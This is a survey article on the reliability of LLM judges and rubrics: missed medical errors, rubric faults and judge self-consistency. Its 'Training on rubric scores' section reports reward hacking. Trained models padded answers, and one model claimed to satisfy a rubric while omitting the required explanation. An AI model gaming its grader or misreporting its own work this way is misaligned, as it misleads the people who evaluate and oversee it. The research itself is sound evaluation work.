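A better judge would solve only part of this problem, because it still could not tell from the open-form question which reading the examiners intended. The question's author can restore the missing information to the question or add answers for the other readings to the key. The experts in Lasik and colleagues' study could also discard unclear or outdated questions, and did so in 167 of their 1,200 assessments.

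### Other valid methods

A correct explanation can also take an entirely different approach from the key. For the ice question, a model's answer could be that the water and ice together have the least potential energy when the denser water lies underneath. This is a sound reason for ice to float, but it doesn't mention an upward push, so it would lose the point for that criterion. A correct proof can lose points in the same way.

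In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) compared several sets of instructions for grading proofs. They were training a small model to solve olympiad problems and needed a judge to mark each proof from 0 to 7. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with points for intermediate steps and a list of deductions.

One prompt tells the judge to treat the scheme as advice and put mathematical validity first. If a proof uses a different valid method, the judge matches its steps to the parts of the scheme with the same logical role and awards the points for them. The judge must not deduct points for a different order, different supporting results, a correct shortcut or the omission of a step that the other method doesn't need. A stricter prompt also allows this matching, but requires the judge to follow the scheme and penalise any omitted step.

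A valid shortcut could receive different marks under the two prompts. Suppose the scheme gives one point for an intermediate result and six for the rest, and a proof correctly reaches the conclusion without that result. The permissive prompt allows all seven points, while the strict one calls for a deduction.

Even so, marks given under the strict prompt agreed better with human marks. On 438 proofs for 22 competition problems, with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the average error was 1.21 with the strict prompt and 1.43 with the permissive one. Qu and colleagues measured each mark relative to the average for the same problem, so lowering every mark equally would not have reduced the error.

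This comparison doesn't show that judges should mark down alternative methods, because it doesn't separate the proofs that used them from the rest. If few proofs used them, the permissive instructions would have had little chance to help. A small judge may also have trouble distinguishing valid shortcuts from gaps in the argument, so permission to accept shortcuts could lead it to accept gaps too. The best prompt could be different for a stronger judge.

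Qu and colleagues also gave judges the same proofs with and without a complete reference proof. Adding the reference proof made the results slightly worse in all three configurations they tried. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average error rose from 1.19 to 1.26. However, the judges already had a detailed marking scheme, and the test compared their marks with Gemini 3 Pro's instead of human ones, so the result is weak evidence of what a reference proof would add for a judge with a vaguer rubric.

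A marking scheme can also list alternative approaches. In one of Qu and colleagues' problems, the task is to prove that a sequence eventually repeats. The scheme accepts more than one inequality for the first step. It also gives full credit for showing that the sequence stays within limits from some point on, instead of from the beginning. The judge only has to recognise a listed alternative and check that the proof carries it out, instead of working out whether the approach could succeed.

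## What errors do rubrics fail to catch?

A rubric score changes only when the judge's verdict on a criterion changes. People who write rubrics list the points they expect to matter, so a false statement about anything else does not lower the score. Suppose a model gives the ice answer from earlier and adds, "Ice floats in pure alcohol for the same reason." That is false, because alcohol is less dense than ice, but no criterion covers alcohol, so the answer scores 0.67 with or without the sentence.

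An incomplete answer key leads judges to reject correct answers, whereas an incomplete rubric leads them to accept wrong statements. The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where one wrong number in an otherwise good answer can injure someone.

### Generic and specific criteria

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, September 2026) starts from MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each come with a correct answer and a hallucinated one, which is convincing but factually wrong. Many of the correct answers referred to a source study with phrases such as "our findings", but the hallucinated ones almost never did. The researchers removed those pairs so that judges couldn't use the phrases to identify the correct answer, which left 490 pairs.

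Three judges then graded every answer with three kinds of rubric. The generic rubric had the same 12 criteria for every question, including one requiring medical accuracy. OpenRubrics, a model that writes rubrics, produced about 8 criteria per question, but it is instructed to write universal principles. RubricHub, another rubric generator, produced about 29 criteria per question and included specific facts in them.

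The table gives the paired AUROC, which compares each correct answer only with its hallucinated partner.

| Judge | Generic | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.626 | 0.785 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.826 |

Every judge did best with RubricHub, which narrowed the gap between the best and worst judge from 0.21 with the generic rubric to 0.04. A judge with a generic rubric has to rely on its own medical knowledge. On the 195 hardest pairs, Qwen3-14B with the generic rubric scored the hallucinated answer above the correct one 47% of the time and below it 26%.

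GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the generic rubric, even though OpenRubrics tailored its criteria to each question. The generic rubric at least has criteria that directly cover factual accuracy, and those criteria produced most of the gap between GPT-4.1's scores for the answers. Tailoring a rubric to the question may not help much if the criteria don't give the judge facts to check.

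RubricHub had unusually good conditions because it was given most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. On the hard pairs, a small language model that only checked whether the abstract supported each answer did about as well as the judges using RubricHub. Farrow and colleagues expect worse results when the rubric's author has no such source.

The researchers had a model sort RubricHub's criteria for the hard pairs to find out which ones mattered. It classified 79% as checks of a specific fact and the rest as judgments of qualities such as tone or structure. When they removed the fact-checking criteria, GPT-4.1's paired AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

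Part of this drop may reflect the rubric being shorter, since removing four in five criteria leaves fewer chances for two scores to differ. Of the fact-checking criteria, 18.5% gave the two answers different scores, compared with 15.0% of the others. Farrow and colleagues report that fact-checking criteria were about twice as likely to do so, but that figure leaves out criteria that neither answer met. Removing the same number of criteria at random would show how much of the drop came from removing fact-checking criteria in particular.

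### One planted error per answer

The main experiment used three medical benchmarks. HealthBench and HealthBench Professional have rubrics written by physicians, and LiveMedBench takes real cases from the internet. OpenAI's o3 answered about 500 questions from each. Two models identified which of 13 types of error could fit each answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, without access to the rubric, then planted one error and changed as little else as possible. A program checked the size of each edit, and another model checked that the error was present, could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and left the text fluent.

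Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one pair, the damaged answer suggested aspirin for a child with an ear infection, though aspirin can cause a dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in children. Reviewers were divided about invented citations, since a fake study that supports a true claim may not change what anyone does.

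The judge for each benchmark then graded the original and damaged answers separately with that benchmark's rubric. GPT-5.4 graded HealthBench Professional, and GPT-4.1 graded the other two.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Damaged scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
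| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Even the 31.1% for HealthBench is probably too high. A judge that grades two texts separately can change a verdict for no good reason, and some of these changes will favour the original. If they favour each version equally often, the number of damaged answers that scored higher is an estimate of how many originals scored higher by chance. Subtracting these chance results suggests that about 20% of the errors really lowered the score on HealthBench, 9% on LiveMedBench and 3% on HealthBench Professional. The true shares would be somewhat higher if some errors raised the score, as an unnecessary emergency referral might when a rubric rewards caution.

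HealthBench has about 11 criteria per question and HealthBench Professional about 2, which probably explains some of the difference. But within HealthBench, questions with longer rubrics had about the same paired AUROC as those with shorter ones (0.573 and 0.597). On questions with 2 to 6 criteria, the original answer scored higher in 88% of the pairs that didn't tie. On questions with 16 or more, there were fewer ties, but the original scored higher in 68% of the remaining pairs. Many of the extra criteria were unrelated to the error and changed the score in either direction.

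Changing the judge didn't solve the problem either. On a similar set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, ties were the most common result for GPT-4.1 (60%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (52%) and GLM 5.2 (42%). GLM 5.2 had the fewest ties, but it also preferred the damaged answer most often, in 17% of pairs.

Rubrics may also miss more errors when a stronger model wrote the answers. With the same error-planting model, the paired AUROC was 0.608 when o3 wrote the original answers and 0.664 when OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model, wrote them. Judges caught errors less often in long answers, and OpenBioLLM-70B's answers were less than half as long as o3's, but length explained less than half of the gap.

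These were planted errors, and natural ones may be easier or harder to catch. Nobody checked the original answers for errors of their own.

### Which errors passed

The next table shows the HealthBench results for 12 of the 13 error types. It leaves out failing to ask for information, which had only six pairs. Three models also examined the criteria written for each question, and the final column shows how often none of these criteria concerned the planted error.

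| Planted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Damaged scored higher | No criterion on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 47% |
| Too much urgency | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% | 47% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 35% |
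| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | 20.3% | 69.7% | 9.9% | 64% |
| Wrong dosage | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 72% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% | 80% |
| Fabricated evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 88% |

Rubrics can miss errors that their writers didn't anticipate. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can include a criterion that the answer should send the patient to hospital, but can't list every wrong dose, wrong blood-pressure limit or invented study that a model might produce. In every case they saw, the clinical reviewers said that wrong dosages and thresholds could change a patient's care.

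Missing criteria explain only part of the problem. When the damaged answer lacked a step or safeguard, the rubric had a relevant criterion 65% of the time, but the original and damaged answers still tied in more than half of those cases. Across all error types, the damaged answer did worse than the original on a relevant criterion only about 22 percentage points more often than it did better. One reason is that a criterion could count as relevant to a dosage error just because it mentioned the drug, and a criterion such as "recommends paracetamol" is met at any dose. Another is that a criterion the original answer already failed can't lower the damaged answer's score.

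Judges also mark criteria as met when they aren't. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 verdicts in which GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B had marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In 33% of these cases, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In 21%, the answer addressed the right topic but didn't meet the criterion, and in 18%, the judge had inferred a claim that the answer never made. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A better judge makes fewer of these mistakes, but it still misses errors that no criterion in the rubric covers.

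### Reversed statements and padding

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) damaged answers more crudely. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted random sentences or added irrelevant ones, and measured how the scores changed as they damaged more of the text. They used HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions.

Reversing sentences lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. More than 35% of the sentences often had to be affected before the score fell by a quarter.

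The result for reversed sentences is compatible with Farrow and colleagues' finding that most planted errors on HealthBench left the score unchanged, because reversing many sentences is almost certain to affect something that a criterion requires, while a single wrong dose may not. Testing on heavily damaged text can therefore overstate a rubric's sensitivity to the errors that good models make.

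A rubric that measures only whether an explanation contains the required points correctly ignores padding. If the score is meant to show how useful the explanation is to a reader, the rubric needs a criterion such as Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' requirement that explanations be concise.

### Nine faults in rubrics

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RIFT, a classification of nine rubric faults that includes missing criteria. The table illustrates each fault with an invented rubric on why ice floats.

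| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Explains the cause well" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Gives the correct density of ice", with no figure to compare |
| Several demands in one criterion | "Mentions the density and the upward push" |
| Missing criteria | No criterion on how the molecules are arranged |
| Misalignment with the task | "Describes how glaciers form" |
| Rigidity | "Uses the term 'hydrogen bond'" |
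| Redundancy | "Says ice is less dense than water" and "Says water is denser than ice" |
| Hackability | "Mentions density", which an answer can do while getting it backwards |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 1 point for the cause and 3 for correct spelling |

Subjective language, ungrounded verification and combined demands make a rubric less reliable because judges can interpret the same criterion differently. The other faults affect whether the rubric measures the right thing. Someone who adds very specific criteria to catch more errors can easily make the rubric too rigid, so that correct answers expressed differently lose points.

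Aich and colleagues planted faults in 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and computing tasks. They calculated 17 measures of each rubric's quality, such as how relevant its criteria were. A simple statistical classifier used the changes in these measures to identify which of eight faults had been planted, and it was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time when it read the rubric and named the fault directly, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

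The comparison gave the classifier an advantage, because it had learned from labelled examples and could use the difference between each damaged rubric and its original. Someone checking a new rubric has no faultless version to compare it with. Still, Claude's results are a reason not to rely on a model's judgment of whether a rubric is good.

Aich and colleagues also found that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by playing five expert roles. The result therefore shows that a model and the rubric writers disagreed about priorities, and the writers may have been right.

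### Remedies and their costs

Adding criteria for the errors that a rubric misses helps with some types of error, but not much when the judge also needs to know the right number. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 error types into criteria worth −7 points each and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. The matching criterion caught 91% of fabricated evidence, 86% of excessive urgency and 62% of wrong treatments, but only 31% of wrong dosages, 17% of wrong thresholds and 2% of missing steps.

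The result for fabricated evidence is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4.1 also flagged real studies as fabricated. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of the answers. It also flagged 8 of 10 answers that cited older real studies. The criterion for failing to ask for information was also unusable, because GPT-4.1 applied it to about 45% of the original answers.

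*Rubricon* automates the search for missing criteria. A model writes deliberately bad answers that the current rubric might accept, a separate reviewer lists their defects without seeing the rubric, and another model call turns the defects into new criteria. This extends the rubric only to the kinds of errors that a model produces. The resulting scores agreed with expert-written rubrics better than scores from other automatic methods did. However, HealthBench was one of the standards for comparison, and a generated rubric can match its rankings while missing the same wrong dosages that HealthBench misses.

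Another approach is to check every claim in an answer, whether or not the rubric mentions it. Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, search the web for each claim and decide whether the results supported it. They tested this on 380 pairs that had tied under the rubric. The method extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors.

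It also flagged the original text as unsupported in 55.3% of the pairs. Some of these flags may be right, but if answers were scored only by these flags, the paired AUROC would be 0.61, which is better than the 0.50 from a tied rubric but far from enough to grade an answer. More careful checking costs more. MedScore, a fact checker designed for medicine, split each answer into about 170 claims, and the researchers could not afford to verify them all.

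Claim checking can't replace the rubric, because it scores what an answer says and not what a full answer should contain, as *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out. An answer consisting of a single true sentence would pass claim checking.

### Training on rubric scores

The errors a rubric misses matter more when developers use its scores as a training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 while factual correctness fell by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, so a model could gain points more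 easily by adding content than by avoiding errors. This may explain the results, but Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence is only correlational. The correctness ratings also came from models rather than physicians.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with the same starting model. After training, its answers were nearly four times as long, and the share of sentences that GPT-5.4 judged both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. Adding two general criteria, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, raised the share only to 27.6%. These rubrics have about 26 criteria per question, so two more probably counted for little in the total score.

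Ryu and colleagues had more success when they used the harmonic mean of the rubric score and the estimated share of necessary and correct sentences, as in the F1 score. High coverage then couldn't make up for a text full of errors and padding. The share of necessary and correct sentences rose to 53.2%, and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 68.0% of the time, up from 3.1% with the ordinary rubric reward. Rubric coverage was slightly lower, at 32.5% instead of 35.7%, and the judge had to assess every sentence during training.

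Training on rubric scores can reward a model for omitting the explanation. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. The researchers regraded the suspicious responses, instructing the grader to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content.

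## How often does one judge contradict itself?

A judge can change its verdict when it grades the same text twice, so the tests with planted medical errors had to allow for chance. Recent studies estimate that two runs disagree from 0.13% to more than 25% of the time, depending on the judge, its settings and the kind of verdict.

One change of verdict can matter a good deal. On the structure criterion, it moves the ice answer's score from 0.67 to 1.00.

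### Why identical text can get different marks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a number $z_i$ for every token it could write next, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose a judge at temperature 1 writes "met" with a probability of 60% and "unmet" with 40%. At temperature 0.6, the probability of "met" rises to 66%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the judge should write "met" every time. Many judges write a rationale before the verdict, and a different word early in the rationale can change the verdict.

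In practice, hosted judges still vary at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists three possible causes from earlier work. The first is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order. The second possible cause is that many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parts, and other users' requests can affect which parts. The third is that the provider may run the same model on different hardware. Each effect is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model writes, and everything after that token may differ.

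Judges contradict themselves less when researchers lower the temperature, which is direct evidence that sampling contributes. The evidence for the serving effects is weaker. Ayyagari measured how much verdicts varied at temperature 0 but had no access to the servers, and so treats all three causes as hypotheses.

### Three runs with older judges

In *Rating Roulette* (October 2025), Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open-weights models each grade the same texts three times at temperature 0.6. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha has the same scale as kappa, and researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

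| Judge | Is this summary consistent with the article? | Which chatbot did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

None of them reached 0.8 on either task. On the chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried switching sampling off. On the summaries, the judges' agreement with human labels fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs of the same judge. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that making judges more consistent makes them less accurate. Taking the majority verdict of three runs had a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

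### Fifty runs of close contests

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, June 2026) repeated each comparison many more times, 50 per judge. It used 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen to be close in quality. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, ran at temperature 1 and could pick either answer or declare a tie.

On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the questions got the same verdict all 50 times. The average is higher because on 8 of the 29 questions, more than 20% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. On one reasoning question the figure was 56%, which is possible only because the judge could also declare ties.

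At temperature 0, with ten trials per question, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to serving effects. However, the order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so some of these changes may be reactions to the order.

### Ten reruns at temperature 0

The most detailed measurements come from Ayyagari's September 2026 study. Ten models answered the questions in three benchmarks once, and four judges each graded those answers ten times at temperature 0, all on Google's cloud platform. In Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares each answer with one from a 2023 version of GPT-4. In MT-Bench, the judge gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10.

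Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which differs from Yagubyan's measure. If a judge prefers one answer in nine runs and the other answer in the tenth, 10% of its verdicts differ from the majority. But the tenth run disagrees with each of the other nine, so 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%, disagree. For MT-Bench, a flip is a change in which of two models leads on a question, including a change to or from a tie. The MT-Bench column covers only the first turn because the judges saw the second-turn questions without the conversation those questions referred to.

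| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, never changed its verdict on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, which gives an overall disagreement rate of about 5%. The judges differed in how many comparisons they changed their verdicts on, but on those comparisons the disagreement rate was similar for every judge, between 34% and 40%.

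A figure near 40% means that most of the disputed comparisons were toss-ups. If every disputed comparison had a single odd verdict out of ten, two runs would disagree only 20% of the time. If all the splits from 9–1 to 1–9 were equally common, they would disagree 40.7% of the time. For Gemini, only 26% of the disputed comparisons had a single odd verdict.

These flips hardly affected Gemini's ranking of the ten models. The top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. Lower down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had almost equal win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (0.396 and 0.393), and their order reversed in four of the ten runs. The other judges' first places were also stable, but the set of models in Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5's top five often changed despite its flip rate of only 0.13%,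 because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

The errors largely cancel when a benchmark has hundreds of prompts. Count a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If two runs disagree with probability $f$, the variance of a single verdict around its own average is at most $f/2$. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, the judge's inconsistency therefore gives a model's win rate a standard deviation of at most

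$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0494/2}{500}} = 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. The choice of prompts matters more. A model that wins 70% of its comparisons would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/500}$, or about 2 points, from one random set of 500 prompts to another.

Ayyagari tested how many neighbouring ranks this leaves in doubt by re-ranking the models 20,000 times. For each run, a program drew a new set of prompts at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and picked one of the ten verdicts for each prompt. A neighbouring pair counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in less than 95% of the runs. With Gemini as the judge, 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and 4 of the 9 on AlpacaEval 2 were unresolved.

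When the program instead used each judge's average verdict, removing the effect of inconsistency, the counts of unresolved pairs for Gemini stayed at 6 and 4. When it kept the prompts fixed and varied only the judge's verdicts, the counts were 3 and 2. So the judge's inconsistency alone was enough to leave some pairs unresolved, but those pairs were already unresolved because the set of prompts was limited. Across all the judges, inconsistency added only one unresolved pair, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard. The counts also depend on how closely matched the ten models are.

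The flip rates may be too low because Ayyagari did not turn off caching, where a service stores a response and returns it again without rerunning the model. If the service cached Claude Haiku 4.5's responses more often than the other models', Haiku would look steadier than it is. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget available, 128 tokens, and might be more or less stable with its normal budget.

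A judge's flip rate can also differ between experiments. In a pilot on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 2.86%, about 22 times its rate in the main study. In the pilot, it compared two closely related models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and gave its verdict in free text. In the main study, it compared each model with the old GPT-4 and had to fill in a structured form. Either change could explain the difference.

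### Why the numbers differ so much

Judges give some of their most stable results when they grade single criteria. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), GPT-OSS-20B judged whether solutions to mathematics problems met each criterion of a rubric. It graded ten solutions ten times each, and its repeated verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. Each solution had about seven criteria, so if verdicts changed independently, about one solution in nine would receive at least one different verdict on a second run.

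Marks on a wide scale can also be stable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small local models mark 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same mark all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%.

The table gives each result as the chance that two runs disagree. Where a study reported a different measure, the figure is calculated from it and is sometimes only a minimum.

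| Task | Judge | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better chatbot (Haldar and Hockenmaier) | Qwen3-32B, temperature 0.6 | at least 26% |
| Choose between two close answers (Yagubyan) | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, temperature 1 | at least 14% |
| Compare an answer with a fixed baseline (Ayyagari) | Four judges, temperature 0 | 0.13% to 9.7% |
| Give a mark from 0 to 100 (Tiwari) | Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 2% to 8% |
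| Decide whether a criterion is met (Xie and colleagues) | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% |

These studies used different judges, temperatures and texts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the task. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that a judge's verdict changes easily when the choice is close. Comparing two good answers is a close choice by design, while most solutions clearly meet or clearly miss a specific criterion.

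However, a yes-or-no format doesn't guarantee stability. The question about summaries in *Rating Roulette* also had only two answers, yet Llama 3.1 70B barely agreed with itself. The prompt counted omitting key points as an inconsistency, and every summary omits something, so the judge had to decide each time which omissions mattered. The question was more like a vague criterion such as "explains the cause well" than a specific one.

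The same judge can also give different results when it rates two answers than when it compares them. Yagubyan had the judges rate each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. Repeated ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so a single rating was uncertain by about 1.2 points either way. The average ratings of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons create differences that aren't there. However, the judges could have declared a tie, and the ratings averaged above 9, which left little room to show that one answer was better. A direct comparison may instead detect smaller differences than a rating does. The study had no human verdicts to show which explanation is correct.

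### A stable judge can still be wrong

A judge that gives every answer 0.85 never contradicts itself, but its marks don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Its AUROC is 0.5, no better than random marking.

The judge that always gives 0.85 would get a perfect result on some measures of stability. One is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of repeated scores divided by their average, which is zero for that judge. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a coefficient of 0.244% for a judge that rates literature surveys from 1 to 10, which amounts to 0.02 points for a score of 8.3. It also reports a kappa of 0.65 between its judge and human experts, compared with 0.70 between the experts themselves. Only the agreement with experts shows that the judge's stable scores are related to quality.

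Tiwari's judges were very stable but not very accurate. Nine people had marked the same 300 answers, which came from a small version of GPT-2, and their marks agreed unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967. The correlation between the judge's marks and the human average was only 0.275 for Llama 3 8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama was the more consistent of the two, but its marks differed from the human ones by an average of 27.7 points, compared with 18.6 for Qwen. Llama repeated its marks almost perfectly, but on mathematics their correlation with the human marks was only 0.03.

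The judge in the step-wise rubric study was much better, but it too was more consistent than accurate. Its verdicts matched human annotations on 89.3% of 664 rubric items and matched each other 98.3% of the time. If the 98.3% figure holds for all 664 items, replacing each verdict with the judge's majority verdict would change at most about 1.7% of them. Repeated grading could therefore raise agreement with the humans to at most about 91%.

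### Identical and equally good answers

Another way to test a judge is to show it two copies of the same answer, where the only right verdict is a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* with 102 answers from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Dark current is the signal a light sensor gives off in complete darkness, and the paper uses the term for a judge's preference between identical answers. Neither Qwen2.5-32B nor Qwen3.6-35B ever preferred one copy, with either a neutral or a strict prompt. With a sample of this size, the true rate of such preferences could still be as high as 2.9%.

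A judge that always declares a tie would pass this test, so Usami and colleagues also showed the judges each answer next to a worse one. Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer 82.4% of the time with the neutral prompt but only 58.8% with the strict prompt, mainly because its ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 comparisons. Its wrong choices also fell, from 35 to 16, so the strict prompt might still be preferable where a wrong choice does more harm than a tie. The identical-answer test couldn't show these differences, because its result was 0 out of 102 with both prompts.

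It also reveals little about how judges treat equally good answers that are worded differently. In an earlier experiment at temperature 0, Usami and colleagues tested three judges on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist items. Llama 3.1 8B preferred one answer in 100% of comparisons, Qwen2.5-14B in 99.2% and Qwen2.5-32B in 25.8%, although all three had declared a tie on every pair of identical, non-blank texts.

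The judges saw each pair in both orders, which shows whether these preferences followed the position or the text. Llama chose the answer in the same position both times in 58 of the 60 pairs, so the order almost completely determined its verdict. Qwen2.5-14B stuck to one position in 32 pairs, but in 27 others it chose the same text in both orders. Some of those 27 choices may be justified, because two answers can meet the same checklist and still differ in quality.

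To avoid that doubt, Usami and colleagues also tested pairs of short computer programs. They ran both programs in each pair on every permitted input to confirm that the programs gave the same results. Three newer judges declared a tie on all 96 pairs in both orders. The prompt told the judges to consider only correctness and ignore style, which gave them a much clearer standard than they have for ordinary text.

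### What repeated grading removes

A judge's mark for an answer can be written as

$$m_r = q + b + e_r$$

where $q$ is the mark the answer deserves, $b$ is the error that the judge makes every time, and $e_r$ is the part that changes from run to run. The average of $n$ runs still contains all of $b$, but the standard deviation of the random part shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. With Yagubyan's figure of 0.60 points for a single rating, it falls to 0.30 after 4 runs and 0.15 after 16. Llama 3 8B's marks in Tiwari's study were 23 points too high on average, a matter of severity, and no number of reruns would change that.

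Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes a judge's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, whether that verdict is right or wrong. If a judge has a 60% chance of giving the right verdict on an answer in each run, the majority of 11 independent runs will be right 75% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the majority will be right 25% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Voting helped in *Rating Roulette* because the judges were right more often than wrong on most of the summaries where their verdicts varied between runs.

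Yagubyan worked out how many runs it takes to find a judge's usual verdict. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. On average, it took 3 runs to reach 90% agreement with that majority and 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

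For comparing models over a whole benchmark, adding prompts usually helps more than adding runs. In the Arena-Hard example, removing all of Gemini's inconsistency would reduce the standard deviation of a 70% win rate from about 2.0 points to 1.9. Doubling the number of prompts would reduce it to 1.4.

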